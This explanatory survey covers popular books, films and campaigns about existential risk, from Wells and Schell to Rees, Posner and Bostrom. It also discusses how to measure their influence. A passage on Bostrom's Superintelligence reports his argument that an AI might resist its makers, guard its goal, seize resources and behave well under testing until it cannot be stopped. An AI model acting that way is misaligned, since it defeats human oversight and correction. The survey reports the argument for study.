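# Popular books, films and media campaigns about existential risk

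## What is an existential risk, and what would show that a book or film changed minds?

An existential risk is a threat that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. The usual candidates are nuclear war, engineered pandemics, extreme climate change and advanced artificial intelligence. Since the middle of the twentieth century, scientists, philosophers, novelists and film-makers have tried to interest the public in such threats through books for general readers, television drama, cinema, documentaries and podcasts.

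Sundaram and Mani (2025), in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, trace the study of existential risk to science fiction and to "concerned scientists", such as the nuclear physicists who grew uneasy about the uses of their own work. Those scientists wanted to alert the public as well as policymakers, which explains why so many of them wrote popular books. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later coined the term "existential risk" and in 2002 proposed a unified field of study under that name.

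### Existential catastrophe and global catastrophe

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or another event that permanently destroys most of humanity's long-term potential, and an existential risk is a risk of such a catastrophe. This is close to the definition used by Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six. A reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains that Ord's definition covers three kinds of catastrophe: extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, and a permanent dystopia.

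The philosopher Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, gives several reasons not to define existential catastrophe simply as human extinction. Humanity will die out eventually, if only because the universe will run down, so only premature extinction can count as a catastrophe. It also would not be a disaster in itself if our descendants evolved into another intelligent and sentient species. Above all, some outcomes that leave people alive seem about as bad as extinction, such as a nuclear war after which the few survivors never rebuild advanced civilisation, or an oppressive regime that uses new technology to take permanent control of the world.

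A global catastrophe is a disaster that kills or harms people worldwide, from which humanity may recover. Researchers disagree about how large it must be. Bostrom and Milan Ćirković suggested 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of economic loss. Many later writers use the death of at least 10 per cent of the world's population. Sundaram and Mani adopt this threshold but admit that it is arbitrary. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed, by the highest estimate, 100 million people, or about 5.4 per cent of the world's population, so it meets the first threshold but not the second. Sundaram and Mani count the fourteenth-century Black Death as having reached 10 per cent.

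Two imaginary cases show how a global catastrophe differs from an existential one. If a new virus killed a tenth of humanity, some 800 million people, and the survivors rebuilt within a few generations, that would be a global catastrophe, whether the threshold is 10 million deaths or 10 per cent of the population, but not an existential one. If instead a single government gained control of every country with few deaths, and its surveillance was so effective that nobody could ever remove it, that would be an existential catastrophe because humanity would have lost most of what it might have become.

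The second case also shows a disagreement over terms. Sundaram and Mani treat existential risks as the most extreme subset of global catastrophic risks. But *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* raises the possibility that some transitions to dystopia could involve little or no bloodshed or economic damage. If so, existential risks are a subset of global catastrophic risks only if "catastrophe" covers the loss of a future as well as deaths and economic losses.

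Greaves offers a more exact test of how much potential must be lost. It uses expected value, which is the sum of the values of all possible futures, each weighted by its probability. An event qualifies if it would cause a loss of expected value greater than some large fraction of the loss from immediate, painless extinction. She suggests 90 per cent but thinks 50 per cent is also reasonable. Whether a loss is permanent is even harder to judge. In one of her thought experiments, a dictatorship with powerful AI becomes impossible to overthrow, but only its inner circle knows this, and everyone else still has hope. On her view, the catastrophe occurs at the takeover, even if people learn the truth only later.

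The permanent loss of humanity's future is difficult to show on film. Most disaster films show global catastrophes instead, with floods, explosions and a band of survivors. A viewer may come away afraid of floods without learning anything about that permanent loss.

Those who write about existential risk think that this gap is enormous. Bostrom (2012), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison of peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and one that kills everyone. Parfit believed that most people see the greater difference between peace and the 99 per cent war. He thought the difference between 99 and 100 per cent was greater, because killing everyone would also prevent all the generations that might have followed. Bostrom calculates that if a billion people could live on Earth at any one time for another billion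 years, at least 10^16 future lives (ten million billion) are at stake.

The conclusion depends on the disputed premise that it is bad if possible people never come to exist. "Person-affecting" theories judge how bad an outcome is by its effects on particular people, and Greaves notes that it is unclear what they imply about extinction. Philosophers who give very strong priority to preventing suffering are also less likely to regard early extinction as bad.

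### Longtermism and effective altruism

Weak longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, while strong longtermism holds that it is the most important one. The philosopher William MacAskill coined the term "longtermism" in 2017 (Steele, 2022, *Longtermism*) and later argued for the weak form in a popular book.

Greaves and MacAskill (2021) argue in *The case for strong longtermism* that the far future should matter most in the most important decisions people face today, such as how a society should spend its money. They claim that in those decisions, every option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and delivers much larger benefits there than in the near future. The far future is everything after some distant date, such as a hundred years from now. They measure near-term good against distributing malaria bednets,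 which saves a life for around $4,000, and claim that the best spending on the far future does many times more good in expectation.

Concern about existential risk does not require longtermism of either kind. Someone who cares only about people now alive has ample reason to prevent a war that would kill all of them, and a longtermist may want to improve political institutions or moral values while giving little thought to extinction. So if a survey finds more fear of nuclear war after a film, that is not evidence that longtermism has spread.

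Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good. *Effective altruism in depth*, the movement's own introduction, describes it as both a research field and a practical project. Ord and MacAskill both belong to the movement, and in 2009 they founded Giving What We Can. Berkey's *Public Philosophy in Effective Altruism* describes how the organisation encourages people to pledge at least 10 per cent of their income to effective charities. An organised community therefore already existed when Ord's and MacAskill's books appeared, and its members were likely early readers who needed little persuading.

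### The main works in order

The following works recur in discussions of the subject, or mark a change in what general audiences read and saw.

- 1957: *On the Beach*, Nevil Shute's novel about the last survivors of a nuclear war. Stanley Kramer's film followed in 1959.
- 1982: *The Fate of the Earth*, Jonathan Schell's book on nuclear war and extinction.
- 1983: *The Day After*, an American television film about a nuclear attack on the Midwest.
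- 2003: *Our Final Century*, by the British astronomer Martin Rees.
- 2004: *Catastrophe: Risk and Response*, by the American judge Richard Posner, and *The Day After Tomorrow*, a Hollywood film about abrupt climate change.
- 2014: *Superintelligence*, Bostrom's book on the dangers of advanced AI.
- 2018: *Enlightenment Now*, in which the psychologist Steven Pinker defends the record of human progress and criticises predictions of doom.
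- 2020: *The Precipice*, by Ord.
- 2021: *Don't Look Up*, a satirical film about a comet on course for Earth.
- 2022: *What We Owe the Future*, by MacAskill.
- 2025: *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, on AI.

### From publication to effect

Several separate steps lie between a work's release and any change in the world. Reach is the number of people who bought, read, watched or heard the work. Attention is how much the press and the public then discuss its subject. Belief is how likely people think a catastrophe is, how bad they think it would be, and whether they think anyone can prevent it. Behaviour is what they do, such as giving money, changing career or writing to a politician. Policy uptake is the use of the work's ideas in speeches, official reports, laws or institutions.

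Success at one step between selling a book and changing minds does not prove success at the next. People may not read the copies sold, particularly when one organisation buys thousands to give away. Even a keen reader may not finish a long book. *The Precipice* has 480 pages, although the *Notre Dame* reviewer notes that only about 250 are main text.

Press attention to a book's ideas can have causes other than the book. Steele observes that the press covered MacAskill's ideas heavily when his book appeared in August 2022, and again that November. The November coverage followed the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a prominent funder of effective altruism. A simple count of that year's articles would include the FTX coverage and make the book look more influential than it was.

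Belief is hard to measure even among people known to have read or seen a work. Survey respondents tend to agree with statements that sound decent, such as that future people matter, so high agreement may reflect politeness more than conviction. Fear is also a poor measure of whether people have adopted the belief a work was meant to spread. A frightened viewer may conclude that the problem is hopeless and do nothing, which is a change of mind but not the one the filmmaker wanted.

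A policy change that follows a book may have other causes. The United States passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in 2022, two years after Ord's *The Precipice* came out. The book may have contributed, but Sundaram and Mani attribute much of the recent growth in official attention to the COVID-19 pandemic and the Russia-Ukraine war. Their search of Scopus, a database of scholarly publications, also shows academic output on existential and global catastrophic risk rising steeply from around 2010, a decade before *The Precipice*.

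A book can also influence policy without the public hearing of it. For example, it may sell modestly but reach an adviser who drafts a minister's speech. Sales alone therefore don't prove whether a book had influence.

### Three ways to measure an effect

The cheapest method is to survey people after a film's release and compare those who saw it with those who did not, as researchers did with *The Day After Tomorrow*. The weakness of this method is the selection effect, meaning differences between the two groups that existed before anyone saw the film.

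In a hypothetical town of 1,000 adults, 200 already worry about asteroids. A film about an asteroid opens, and 100 of the worried adults and 100 of the other 800 go to see it. The film changes nobody's mind. A survey then finds that 100 of the 200 viewers are worried (50 per cent), compared with 100 of the 800 non-viewers (12.5 per cent). The gap of 37.5 percentage points looks like a powerful effect of the film, but it exists only because worried people were more likely to see it.

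Researchers can reduce the problem by comparing viewers and non-viewers of similar age, education and politics. But they can adjust only for traits they have measured, and prior interest in the subject is often missing from the data. The bias can also hide a real effect, for example if a film attracts mainly people who enjoy explosions and care little about science.

**Before-and-after studies.** Researchers question the same people before and after exposure to a film, book or campaign. In the imaginary town, the result is correctly zero change, because 50 per cent of viewers worry beforehand and 50 per cent worry afterwards.

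This method can't separate the film's effect from that of other events between the two questionnaires. A real asteroid in the news would raise the second figure whatever the film did. The first questionnaire may itself prompt people to think about the subject. Some participants also drop out, seldom at random. If 100 of 200 viewers are worried at first and 50 of the unworried ones ignore the second questionnaire, the result is 100 worried people out of 150, or 67 per cent. That is an apparent rise of 17 points even if nobody changed their mind. Researchers can guard against the effect of outside news by also questioning non-viewers twice and subtracting their change from that of the viewers. This works only if the two groups' answers would have changed by the same amount without the film.

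A questionnaire in the cinema foyer records viewers' mood right after the film, so researchers need to follow up weeks or months later to find out whether it lasted.

**Randomised exposure.** In an experiment, the researcher chooses at random who sees the film. If the town's 1,000 adults are split this way into two groups of 500, each group will contain about 100 worried people, so a later difference larger than chance would produce must come from the film. This is the strongest of the three designs for showing cause.

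Such experiments still have drawbacks. Participants watch because somebody asked them to, and many would never have chosen the film, so it may affect them differently from its real audience. Few volunteers will read a long book for an experiment, so researchers are likely to test only an extract. One compromise is to randomise the invitation. Suppose free tickets raise attendance from 20 to 60 per cent, and 24 per cent of the ticket group worry afterwards, against 20 per cent of the others. Provided the tickets affect worry only by bringing people to the cinema, the film changed the minds of about one in ten of those who went because of the ticket (4 points divided by 40).

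When much of a country watches a television film on the same evening, viewers argue about it at work, newspapers publish editorials and politicians give interviews, so the film also affects people who didn't watch it. Randomly assigning people to watch a film cannot reproduce a national event like this, and an experiment that compares individuals will miss most of its effect. The best evidence of influence on policy usually comes from documents, such as an official's testimony, a citation in a government report, or a draft that changed after its writer had read the book.

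## What did popular books say about human extinction before 2003?

H. G. Wells wrote about human extinction for magazine readers before he was famous as a novelist. In September 1893 *Chambers's Journal* published *On Extinction*, his short article on how species die out. In *The Extinction Of Man*, another essay of that decade, he argued from the fossil record that humans are not exempt. The great reptiles and the sabre-toothed cats disappeared near the height of their power, he wrote, and no dominant species had ever given way to its own descendants. He suggested four possible destroyers: large crabs that come ashore, octopuses that prey on bathers, African ants that spread after European settlers kill the birds that eat them, and a new plague that kills everyone. Only the plague still appears on serious lists of existential risks. Wells complained that every reviewer in London would call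 such a story impossible.

Nuclear weapons made human extinction easier to take seriously. Nevil Shute published the novel *On the Beach* in 1957, and philosophers also began to write on the subject for general readers. Bertrand Russell called for world government in *Has Man a Future?* (1961). Karl Jaspers argued in *The Future of Mankind* (1958) that a free life was worth more than mere existence, so humanity might rightly risk its own survival for freedom.

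Isaac Asimov's *A Choice of Catastrophes* (1979) covered much more than nuclear war. It began with myths of the Day of Judgment and the Twilight of the Gods, then sorted the scientific possibilities into five classes by what they would destroy. According to Kirkus Reviews (1979), the first class would make the whole universe hostile to life, the second would strike the solar system, and the third would strike the Earth. The fourth would destroy the human race, and the fifth would destroy civilisation but leave a few people alive.

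Asimov thought the largest disasters were also the most remote. The sun will not swell into a red giant for about seven billion years, and even a new ice age is probably thousands of years away. The nearer threats were thermonuclear war, which he put in the fourth class, and overpopulation, pollution and dwindling resources, which he put in the fifth. *Kirkus*'s definition of the fifth class does not distinguish temporary from permanent collapse. The reviewer admired Asimov's clear explanations but found his optimism "strained", because he trusted people to be reasonable and gave little evidence that they would be.

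### Schell and the unborn

Jonathan Schell's *The Fate of the Earth* (1982) concentrated on one threat, nuclear war. *The New Yorker* ran it as a series of articles in February 1982. Knopf published the book on 26 April, and it reached a third printing within the month.

The first of the three essays describes what would happen if the superpowers used their arsenals, which then held some 50,000 warheads. Schell thought nuclear war could cause extinction mainly by destroying the ozone layer. Large fireballs would create oxides of nitrogen and carry them into the stratosphere, where they would break down ozone. More ultraviolet light would then reach the ground, blinding animals and insects, scalding crops and killing the tiny organisms on which ocean life depends. Schell did not claim that extinction was certain, and he gave substantial reasons to think it unlikely. But he argued that because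 the stake was infinite, and "a fraction of infinity is still infinity", people should act as if they knew that nuclear war would end the species.

This argument implies that a one-in-a-million risk of extinction is as bad as an even chance, because it treats any chance of extinction as an infinite loss. A government would then have no reason to prefer a policy that cuts the risk from 10 per cent to 1 per cent. Bostrom's later estimate of the number of future lives avoids this problem because it is finite.

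In the second essay, Schell asks what would be lost if humanity went extinct, and he imagines two disasters. In one, a nuclear war kills billions but leaves a few million survivors, who may one day repopulate the Earth. In the other, a substance sterilises everybody without harming them in any other way, and the species dies out. He uses the two cases to separate the deaths of living people from what he calls the second death, the loss of all future generations. Schell published this two years before Parfit made his similar comparison.

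Schell concluded that extinction would wrong the unborn, who are innocent and whom nobody has consulted. This was also his answer to Jaspers. He argued that individuals may sacrifice themselves for others, but humanity has no others to sacrifice itself for, and the few leaders who would start a nuclear war would be sacrificing everyone else.

*The End of the Future*, a review in the London Review of Books, accepted that the loss of future people matters but doubted that Schell had explained why it matters most. If it is good that people exist, or good for them to be born, then what counts is the number of worthwhile lives. Suppose humanity could double the number of future people by settling a second planet. Staying on Earth would then prevent about as many lives as extinction would. Schell's reasons imply that staying would be as bad as extinction, which the reviewer thought Schell himself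 would reject.

Schell also argued that no ideal can justify ending humanity, because people are the source of all standards of worth. The previous objection does not apply to this argument, since an empty second planet would leave plenty of people on Earth to value things, whereas extinction would leave nobody. But the same reasoning removes any standard for judging extinction itself, and Schell admitted that one cannot say "in any simple or unqualified sense" that the end of the world is bad.

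The physicist Brian Martin (1983), in *The fate of extinction arguments*, attacked Schell's science. Martin was active in the peace movement, and three magazines had declined his paper. He wrote that the superpowers were replacing their largest warheads with smaller ones, whose fireballs would put little nitrogen oxide into the stratosphere. Schell's scenario for an attack on the United States used 10,000 megatons, more than the whole Soviet arsenal, which Martin put at about 7,500. Martin estimated that nuclear attacks could kill perhaps 500 million people in a worst case, and that several hundred million more could die if farming or the economy broke down. About 4 billion would survive. He also complained that Schell introduced worst cases as possibilities and later treated them as certainties. By Martin's figures, nuclear war would be a global catastrophe rather than an existential one,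 unless the survivors could never rebuild.

The third essay in Schell's *The Fate of the Earth* calls for complete disarmament and an end to national sovereignty. Kirkus Reviews observed that Schell offered no proposals for bringing this about.

It is uncertain how many minds Schell's book changed. The *London Review* credited Schell with "considerable inspiration" for the American campaign against the arms race, but said the Reagan administration's belligerence had done the most to rouse the public. The sociologist Dennis Wrong (1983) knew several people who said the book had persuaded them to support abolishing nuclear weapons, but he suspected they had long leaned that way.

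### The nuclear-winter campaign of 1983

In 1982 the atmospheric scientists Paul Crutzen and John Birks calculated that smoke from fires after a nuclear war could block much of the sunlight for months, a danger that Martin had allowed for but Schell did not know about. The astronomer Carl Sagan, already famous on television, and four colleagues then modelled the smoke's effect on the climate.

Publicity for the nuclear winter findings began before they were public. According to Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985), a critical account in an American libertarian magazine, the organisers of a conference on the long-term effects of nuclear war hired the public-relations firm Porter & Novelli in April 1983. On 30 October, Sagan's *Nuclear Winter* (1983) described the findings to readers of *Parade*, a Sunday newspaper supplement. Sagan also argued that the superpowers had far more weapons than deterrence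 required, since the world had fewer than 3,000 cities of 100,000 people or more. NTI's *When the People’s Astronomer Risked his Reputation* puts *Parade*'s audience at 10 million, while All Our Yesterdays' *October 30, 1983* (2023) quotes a figure of more than 20 million.

The two-day conference opened in Washington the next day, Halloween. Sagan told the scientists and reporters that he wished his account were only a ghost story. Bruce Fellman recalls in *'Nuclear Winter' Comes In From The Cold* that the prediction then made front pages around the world. Three weeks after the *Parade* article, American television broadcast *The Day After*.

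*Science* published the paper on 23 December. Richard Turco, Owen Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Sagan, whose initials gave the paper the nickname TTAPS, calculated that a war of several thousand megatons could darken the sky and lower temperatures on land to between -15°C and -25°C. In the same issue, the biologist Paul Ehrlich and others examined what this would do to living things and wrote that they could not exclude the extinction of *Homo sapiens*. In 1984 *The Cold and the Dark*, by Ehrlich, Sagan, Donald Kennedy and Walter Orr Roberts, presented the conference findings to general readers.

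Scientists who read about nuclear winter in *Parade* had to wait nearly eight weeks before they could check the calculations in a journal. Powell says in a University of Chicago master's thesis that Sagan's team put publicity ahead of the normal channels of scientific review. Powell is right about the timing, though the paper did go through a journal. Sagan's defenders could reply that a warning about a war that might start at any moment should not wait for a publication date. But publishing in *Parade* first fixed the most alarming version of the theory in readers' minds before other researchers could test it. Martin (1988) later argued in *Nuclear winter* that politics had affected the research from all sides, including the assumptions in the models and the criticisms of them.

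In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a more detailed climate model than Sagan had, found much milder cooling, and judged the apocalyptic conclusions extremely unlikely. Two decades later Alan Robock and colleagues, using a modern climate model, found that smoke from a war fought with most of the remaining American and Russian weapons could cool the planet by 7 to 8°C on average and keep it cold for years. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that more than five billion people could starve after such a war. Researchers still disagree about how much smoke burning cities would produce and how high it would rise. Later research supports Sagan's basic mechanism, but billions of people would survive even under Xia's estimate.

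### Leslie and the doomsday argument

The Canadian philosopher John Leslie covered many more dangers than Schell or Sagan in *The End of the World* (1996). He discussed nuclear war, ozone loss, disease, genetic engineering, asteroids and supernovas, among others. He also asked why anyone should want to prolong human history. But the book is best known for the doomsday argument, which the cosmologist Brandon Carter originated.

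Leslie (2010), in *The risk that humans will soon be extinct*, treats the fact that we are alive now as evidence that humanity will die out soon. Suppose humanity either dies out soon or survives and spreads across the galaxy. If it dies out soon, about 10 per cent of all the people who ever live are alive today. If it spreads across the galaxy, perhaps only one person in 100,000 will have lived as early as we do. Being alive now is therefore 10,000 times more likely if humanity dies out soon.

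If you first put the chance of early extinction at 5 per cent, you multiply that by 10 per cent to get 0.5 per cent, and multiply the other 95 per cent by one in 100,000 to get 0.00095 per cent. Early extinction accounts for 0.5 out of a total of 0.50095, so its probability rises to 99.8 per cent.

Leslie (1996), in *The end is nigh*, said that the argument had raised his own estimate of the risk over the next five centuries from 5 to 40 per cent, which multiplies the odds by about 13 instead of 10,000. He thought the argument was weaker if the number of people who will ever live is not yet determined. *Apocalypse sooner or later*, in Times Higher Education, reports that his book from the same year put humanity's chance of surviving those five centuries at "perhaps as high as 70 per cent", which implies a risk of 30 per cent. Since the two figures differ but appeared in the same year, they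 are best read as a philosopher's rough judgements.

The London Review of Books reviewed Leslie under the title *Apocalypse Not Just Now*, and the review focused more on how people misjudge probability than on the end of the world. The reviewer gave the example of a disease that affects one person in 10,000 and a test that also comes back positive for about 100 healthy people in every 10,000. Most people assume that anyone who tests positive is probably ill, but only about one in 101 is. The doomsday argument depends in the same way on the starting estimate. If you first think early extinction has a one-in-a-million chance, Leslie's argument raises it only to about 1 per cent, so much of his case depends on his catalogue of dangers.

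The philosopher Dennis Dieks had already raised a deeper objection in 1992. If a longer history contains 10,000 times as many people, you are also 10,000 times more likely to exist in it, which cancels out the lower chance of being born this early. Critics answer that this reasoning would make any theory that predicts an enormous population almost certain before anyone had looked at the evidence. Philosophers have not settled the dispute.

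### Joy's warning, and what came later

Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought the subject to readers in the technology industry with *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), a cover story in *Wired*. He traced his anxiety to meeting the inventor Ray Kurzweil at a conference in 1998. He feared robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology most because their products might copy themselves, and because a small group with the right knowledge could misuse them without the factories and rare materials that nuclear weapons need. He reported Leslie's estimate of the risk of human extinction as at least 30 per cent, and proposed that humanity give up some lines of research.

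Schell had already argued that this would be hard, because people do not know how to forget a scientific discovery on purpose and anyone could rediscover what a government suppressed. In a reply to Joy, John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid compared his forecast with the predictions of the 1950s, when enthusiasts expected a nuclear power plant in every home and pessimists expected nuclear apocalypse. A failed forecast about power plants is weak evidence that Joy was wrong about self-copying machines, but it is a good reason to ask how society would shape a technology before assuming the worst.

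The later books kept much of this material. Schell's separate concern for the unborn became central to Ord's and MacAskill's work, and *The Precipice*, like Leslie, surveys many dangers and then estimates the total risk. But none of these earlier authors gave readers a table listing the probability of each risk, which would have let them compare a pandemic with an asteroid or decide where money would do most good. Leslie came closest but, as *Times Higher Education* noted, chose not to combine his separate estimates.

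Before 2003, readers of these books had no organised movement devoted to existential risk as a whole. Schell's and Sagan's readers could join the peace campaigns to stop the arms race, but readers frightened by Leslie's 1996 list of plagues, asteroids and supernovas would have struggled to find any organisation that worked on all of them.

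## What did Martin Rees warn of in 2003, and which books followed before 2020?

John Leslie estimated the risk of extinction over five centuries. In 2003 the cosmologist Martin Rees, then Astronomer Royal, gave odds for a single century, and journalists repeated them widely. He wrote in *Our Final Century* that the odds were "no better than fifty-fifty that our present civilization on Earth will survive" until 2100. The physicist Robert Park quoted the sentence in *End of the world?*, his review of the book in Issues in Science and Technology.

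Rees was warning of a setback to civilisation, not human extinction. In Vision's *Our Fragile Future*, an interview about the book, he explained that he meant a setback as bad as a catastrophic nuclear war, and that he thought it unlikely that everyone would die. "We won't be wiped out," he told the *Newsweek* journalist Brian Braiker. He forecast a global catastrophe and gave no separate odds for an existential one.

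Many people who repeated Rees's claim changed its subject from civilisation to humanity. *Sir Martin Rees*, a BBC profile (Walker, 2003), began by giving the human race a 50/50 chance of surviving another century, then quoted Rees's sentence about civilisation a few paragraphs later. *The Economist* (2019) wrote that Rees had put the risk of human extinction by 2100 at around 50 per cent, according to an extract from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which Rees helped to found at Cambridge. Gazzetta's Greek article from August 2026, *«Η ανθρωπότητα δεν θα φτάσει μέχρι το τέλος του αιώνα»* ("Humanity will not reach the end of the century"), makes the change in its title, although its text gives the odds correctly.

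The publishers were partly to blame for the mistaken idea that Rees had given odds on the survival of humanity, rather than of civilisation. The American publisher's description of *Our Final Hour* (2003) gave the odds that "our species" would survive, and so did the Hay Festival's advertisement for his talk on *Our Final Century* (2003). Rees also made the mistake easy, because straight after giving the odds he wrote that humans might foreclose the whole future of life, and his British subtitle asked whether the human race would survive. Other writers, such as Illing (2018) in *Vox interviews Martin Rees*, correctly applied the odds to civilisation.

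Rees and Toby Ord were estimating different things. Rees's figure is three times Ord's one in six, but it is not a chance of extinction, so it does not mean he was three times as pessimistic.

### Why Rees was worried

In the twentieth century only the leaders of a few states could destroy a civilisation. Rees feared that biotechnology would give similar power to small groups and even individuals. The cult Aum Shinrikyo searched for the Ebola virus in Africa in the 1990s but did not find it. *Worst possible scenarios* (King, 2003) summarised Rees's warning that by 2003 such a group might build the virus in a home laboratory from ingredients ordered over the internet.

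The argument depends on numbers. If ten million people could make a dangerous virus and only one in a million of them wanted to release it, a government would still have to stop all ten attackers.

Rees (2003), in *A planet on the brink of oblivion*, imagined a world where millions of people each had a finger on the button of a doomsday machine. He suspected that society would break down before it reached that point, just as nobody can build a very high house of cards. Long before then, millions of people would be able to cause disasters as bad as the worst terrorist attacks. Rees thought that if such attacks kept happening and everyone knew that nobody could prevent them, fear and economic damage might make society regress, even though most people would survive.

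Rees worried about accidents as much as malice. He told the Italian journalist Stefania Maurizi that Michael Faraday risked at most his own life when he experimented with electricity in the nineteenth century, whereas a modern "bioerror" could start a global epidemic. Rees bet $1,000 that bioterror or bioerror would kill a million people by 2020, and Steven Pinker later accepted the bet.

Rees also discussed physics experiments. Before the Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State first ran its new heavy-ion collider, some physicists had asked whether it might destroy the Earth. One possibility was that the collisions would create a "strangelet", a compressed lump of particles that converts whatever it touches into more of the same. In the South China Morning Post's *Doomsday prophet places a bet against the odds*, Rees put the chance of such an accident at one in a billion at most.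 He still took it seriously because a one-in-a-billion chance of killing six billion people amounts to six expected deaths, before counting the unborn. He asked who should decide whether to take such a risk, which Park thought was the most important question in the book.

Rees treated asteroids, earthquakes and volcanoes as a baseline, because they threaten us no more than they threatened the Romans or the Neanderthals. Human damage to the environment adds to this baseline. According to *Sir Martin Rees on global warming and other things* (Ito, 2004), his main fear about global warming was a sudden and unpredictable change, such as one in ocean circulation.

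Because of these dangers, Rees ended the book with chapters on space. A self-sufficient settlement away from the Earth would survive a disaster that ruined the planet, so its founders would protect humanity's long-term potential as well as their own lives. Rees wanted privately funded pioneers to go, but saw little scientific case for sending astronauts at public expense, since robots were improving. He did not expect many people to follow. A few settlers on Mars would guard against extinction, which he thought unlikely, but would not save civilisation on Earth.

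His proposals for life on Earth were less developed. He considered whether scientists should slow some kinds of research, but concluded that this was probably neither feasible nor desirable because nobody can predict how others will use a discovery. He was also willing to consider much more intrusive surveillance.

### A judgement without a model

Rees did not calculate his figure; he had no model that combined the probabilities of each danger. He told Braiker that he would give much the same odds if he considered only the nuclear threat. In the *Vision* interview he said that his 50-50 odds showed he was "very open-minded" about whether the next hundred years would go well or badly. On that reading, the number mostly expresses uncertainty, as when someone who knows nothing about a coin puts the chance of heads at one half.

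Even odds of surviving from 2003 to 2100 are equivalent to a constant risk of about 0.7 per cent a year. A critic can ask whether the record of near misses since 1945 supports a risk that high, but Rees's book gave no yearly figure to test. Turney (2003), in *Our Final Century by Martin Rees*, called the odds "pretty much guesswork", but did not find this reassuring, because the guesswork follows from the nature of the dangers.

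### The question mark and the reviews

Rees told the investor Joichi Ito over dinner that he had called the book *Our Final Century?*, but the British publisher removed the question mark and the American publisher then changed the title to *Our Final Hour*. His story fits the surviving evidence fairly well. Times Higher Education's *Not so secret story* (2003) still included the question mark on 11 April, less than three weeks before publication. But Campbell (2003), in *Our Final Century*, reports hearing Rees agree on the radio that perhaps he should have added a question mark, as if he had left it out himself.

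Rees said publishers had not been keen on the idea because readers don't like to be depressed. An alarming title was one way to sell a gloomy book, but reviewers complained about it. In *A darker future for our pale blue dot*, Crispin Tickell (2003), a British former diplomat who wrote about the environment, thought the publishers wanted to frighten readers. He recalled the many earlier prophets whose apocalypses never came. He put more faith in "human ingenuity and good sense" than Rees did, and he denied that population growth, pollution or climate change threatened the survival of civilisation. He still found the book persuasive and easy to read.

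Rees answered people who took comfort from the past with the story of a man who falls from a skyscraper and says, as he passes the tenth floor, that he is all right so far. The story exposes a weakness in Tickell's argument, because nobody can observe a fatal disaster in their own history. But it is not evidence that humanity is heading for one.

Favourable reviewers stressed Rees's calm. The philosopher A. C. Grayling, in his review *Apocalypse Now*, found "no element of scaremongering" and carefully described the odds as the chance of surviving the century without a major catastrophe. King recommended a stiff drink and admired Rees's plain prose.

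Park praised Rees's chapters as brilliant essays but rejected outright the danger of "grey goo", the idea that tiny self-copying machines might escape and turn the planet into copies of themselves. He replied that bacteria already copy themselves and have not consumed the Earth, because they run out of food. He also warned that excessive caution harms people. If HIV had appeared a decade earlier, he wrote, doctors could not have detected the infection until patients had full-blown AIDS.

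Turney and Campbell both complained that Rees was much better at identifying dangers than at solving them.

### Posner puts a price on extinction

Richard Posner, an American federal judge who helped found the economic analysis of law, considered how to respond to catastrophic risks in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004). The book concentrates on four dangers: asteroid impacts, particle accelerator accidents, abrupt climate change and bioterrorism. Posner argued that governments neglect them because people find tiny probabilities hard to think about, politicians serve short terms, and few lawyers understand science.

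Posner's remedy was cost-benefit analysis. He put the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion, which he called a conservative estimate. If the Brookhaven collider had a one-in-ten-million chance each year of destroying the world, the expected loss would be $60 million a year, and the physicists would have to show that their discoveries were worth at least that much on top of the running costs.

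He also worked backwards from spending to the risk it implies. A government that spends $4 million a year to remove a threat of extinction, and thinks this is enough, is acting as if the yearly risk were about one in 150 million. When nobody trusts the probabilities, this method replaces a vague complaint about neglect with a number, and scientists can say whether the real risk is higher.

Posner's finite price avoids the problem Jonathan Schell had with infinite losses, but the result depends on the price. His $600 trillion amounts to $100,000 for each of the six billion people alive in 2004 and nothing for their descendants. Anyone who accepts Nick Bostrom's 10^16 future lives would make the loss more than a million times larger, and would then object to almost any experiment with a measurable risk. Economics cannot settle which figure is right, because the disagreement is about whether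 possible people count.

Posner wanted a federal board to review hazardous research, and he was willing to limit civil liberties to prevent bioterrorism. He wrote more for lawyers, economists and officials than for Rees's readers. In 2007, the *Journal of Economic Literature* published Edward Parson's long review essay on Posner's book.

### *Superintelligence* and its famous readers

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that a machine much cleverer than people might gain control of the future, just as the fate of gorillas now depends on humans. Rees had covered this danger only briefly. Bostrom's book opens with a fable about sparrows who want an owl to help them build nests but put off the question of how to tame it.

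Bostrom argued that high intelligence can serve any goal, so a clever machine need not be kind. Whatever its goal, it will usually do better if it stays switched on, keeps its goal unchanged and acquires resources. A machine told to make paperclips could therefore have reason to resist its makers and use up everything they need to live. Testing might not reveal the problem, since a machine that was still weak would do best by behaving well until nobody could stop it. Bostrom concluded that people must solve the problem of control before anyone builds such a machine.

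A university press published the book, which is hard to read, with long classifications and little narrative. Famous readers brought it to a much larger public. In August 2014 Elon Musk recommended it on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Bill Gates recommended it the following year. In January 2015 Musk gave $10 million for research on AI safety through the Future of Life Institute, a charity that works on existential risk. Musk is poor evidence that the book changed minds, because he had told an American television interviewer about his fears of AI in June 2014, before the book came out.

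Reviewers were divided. *The Economist* complained of speculation built on plausible conjecture but considered the subject worth hard thought. The AI researcher Andrew Ng said in 2015 that he did not worry about evil machines for the same reason he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni asked fellows of the main American AI society when superintelligence would arrive. Of the 80 who replied, 92.5 per cent said it would take more than 25 years or never happen. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell answered that Bostrom had not claimed it was imminent, and that a distant danger may still need early work. They were right that Etzioni's poll could not show whether the machines would be safe, because it asked only about timing.

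### *End Times*

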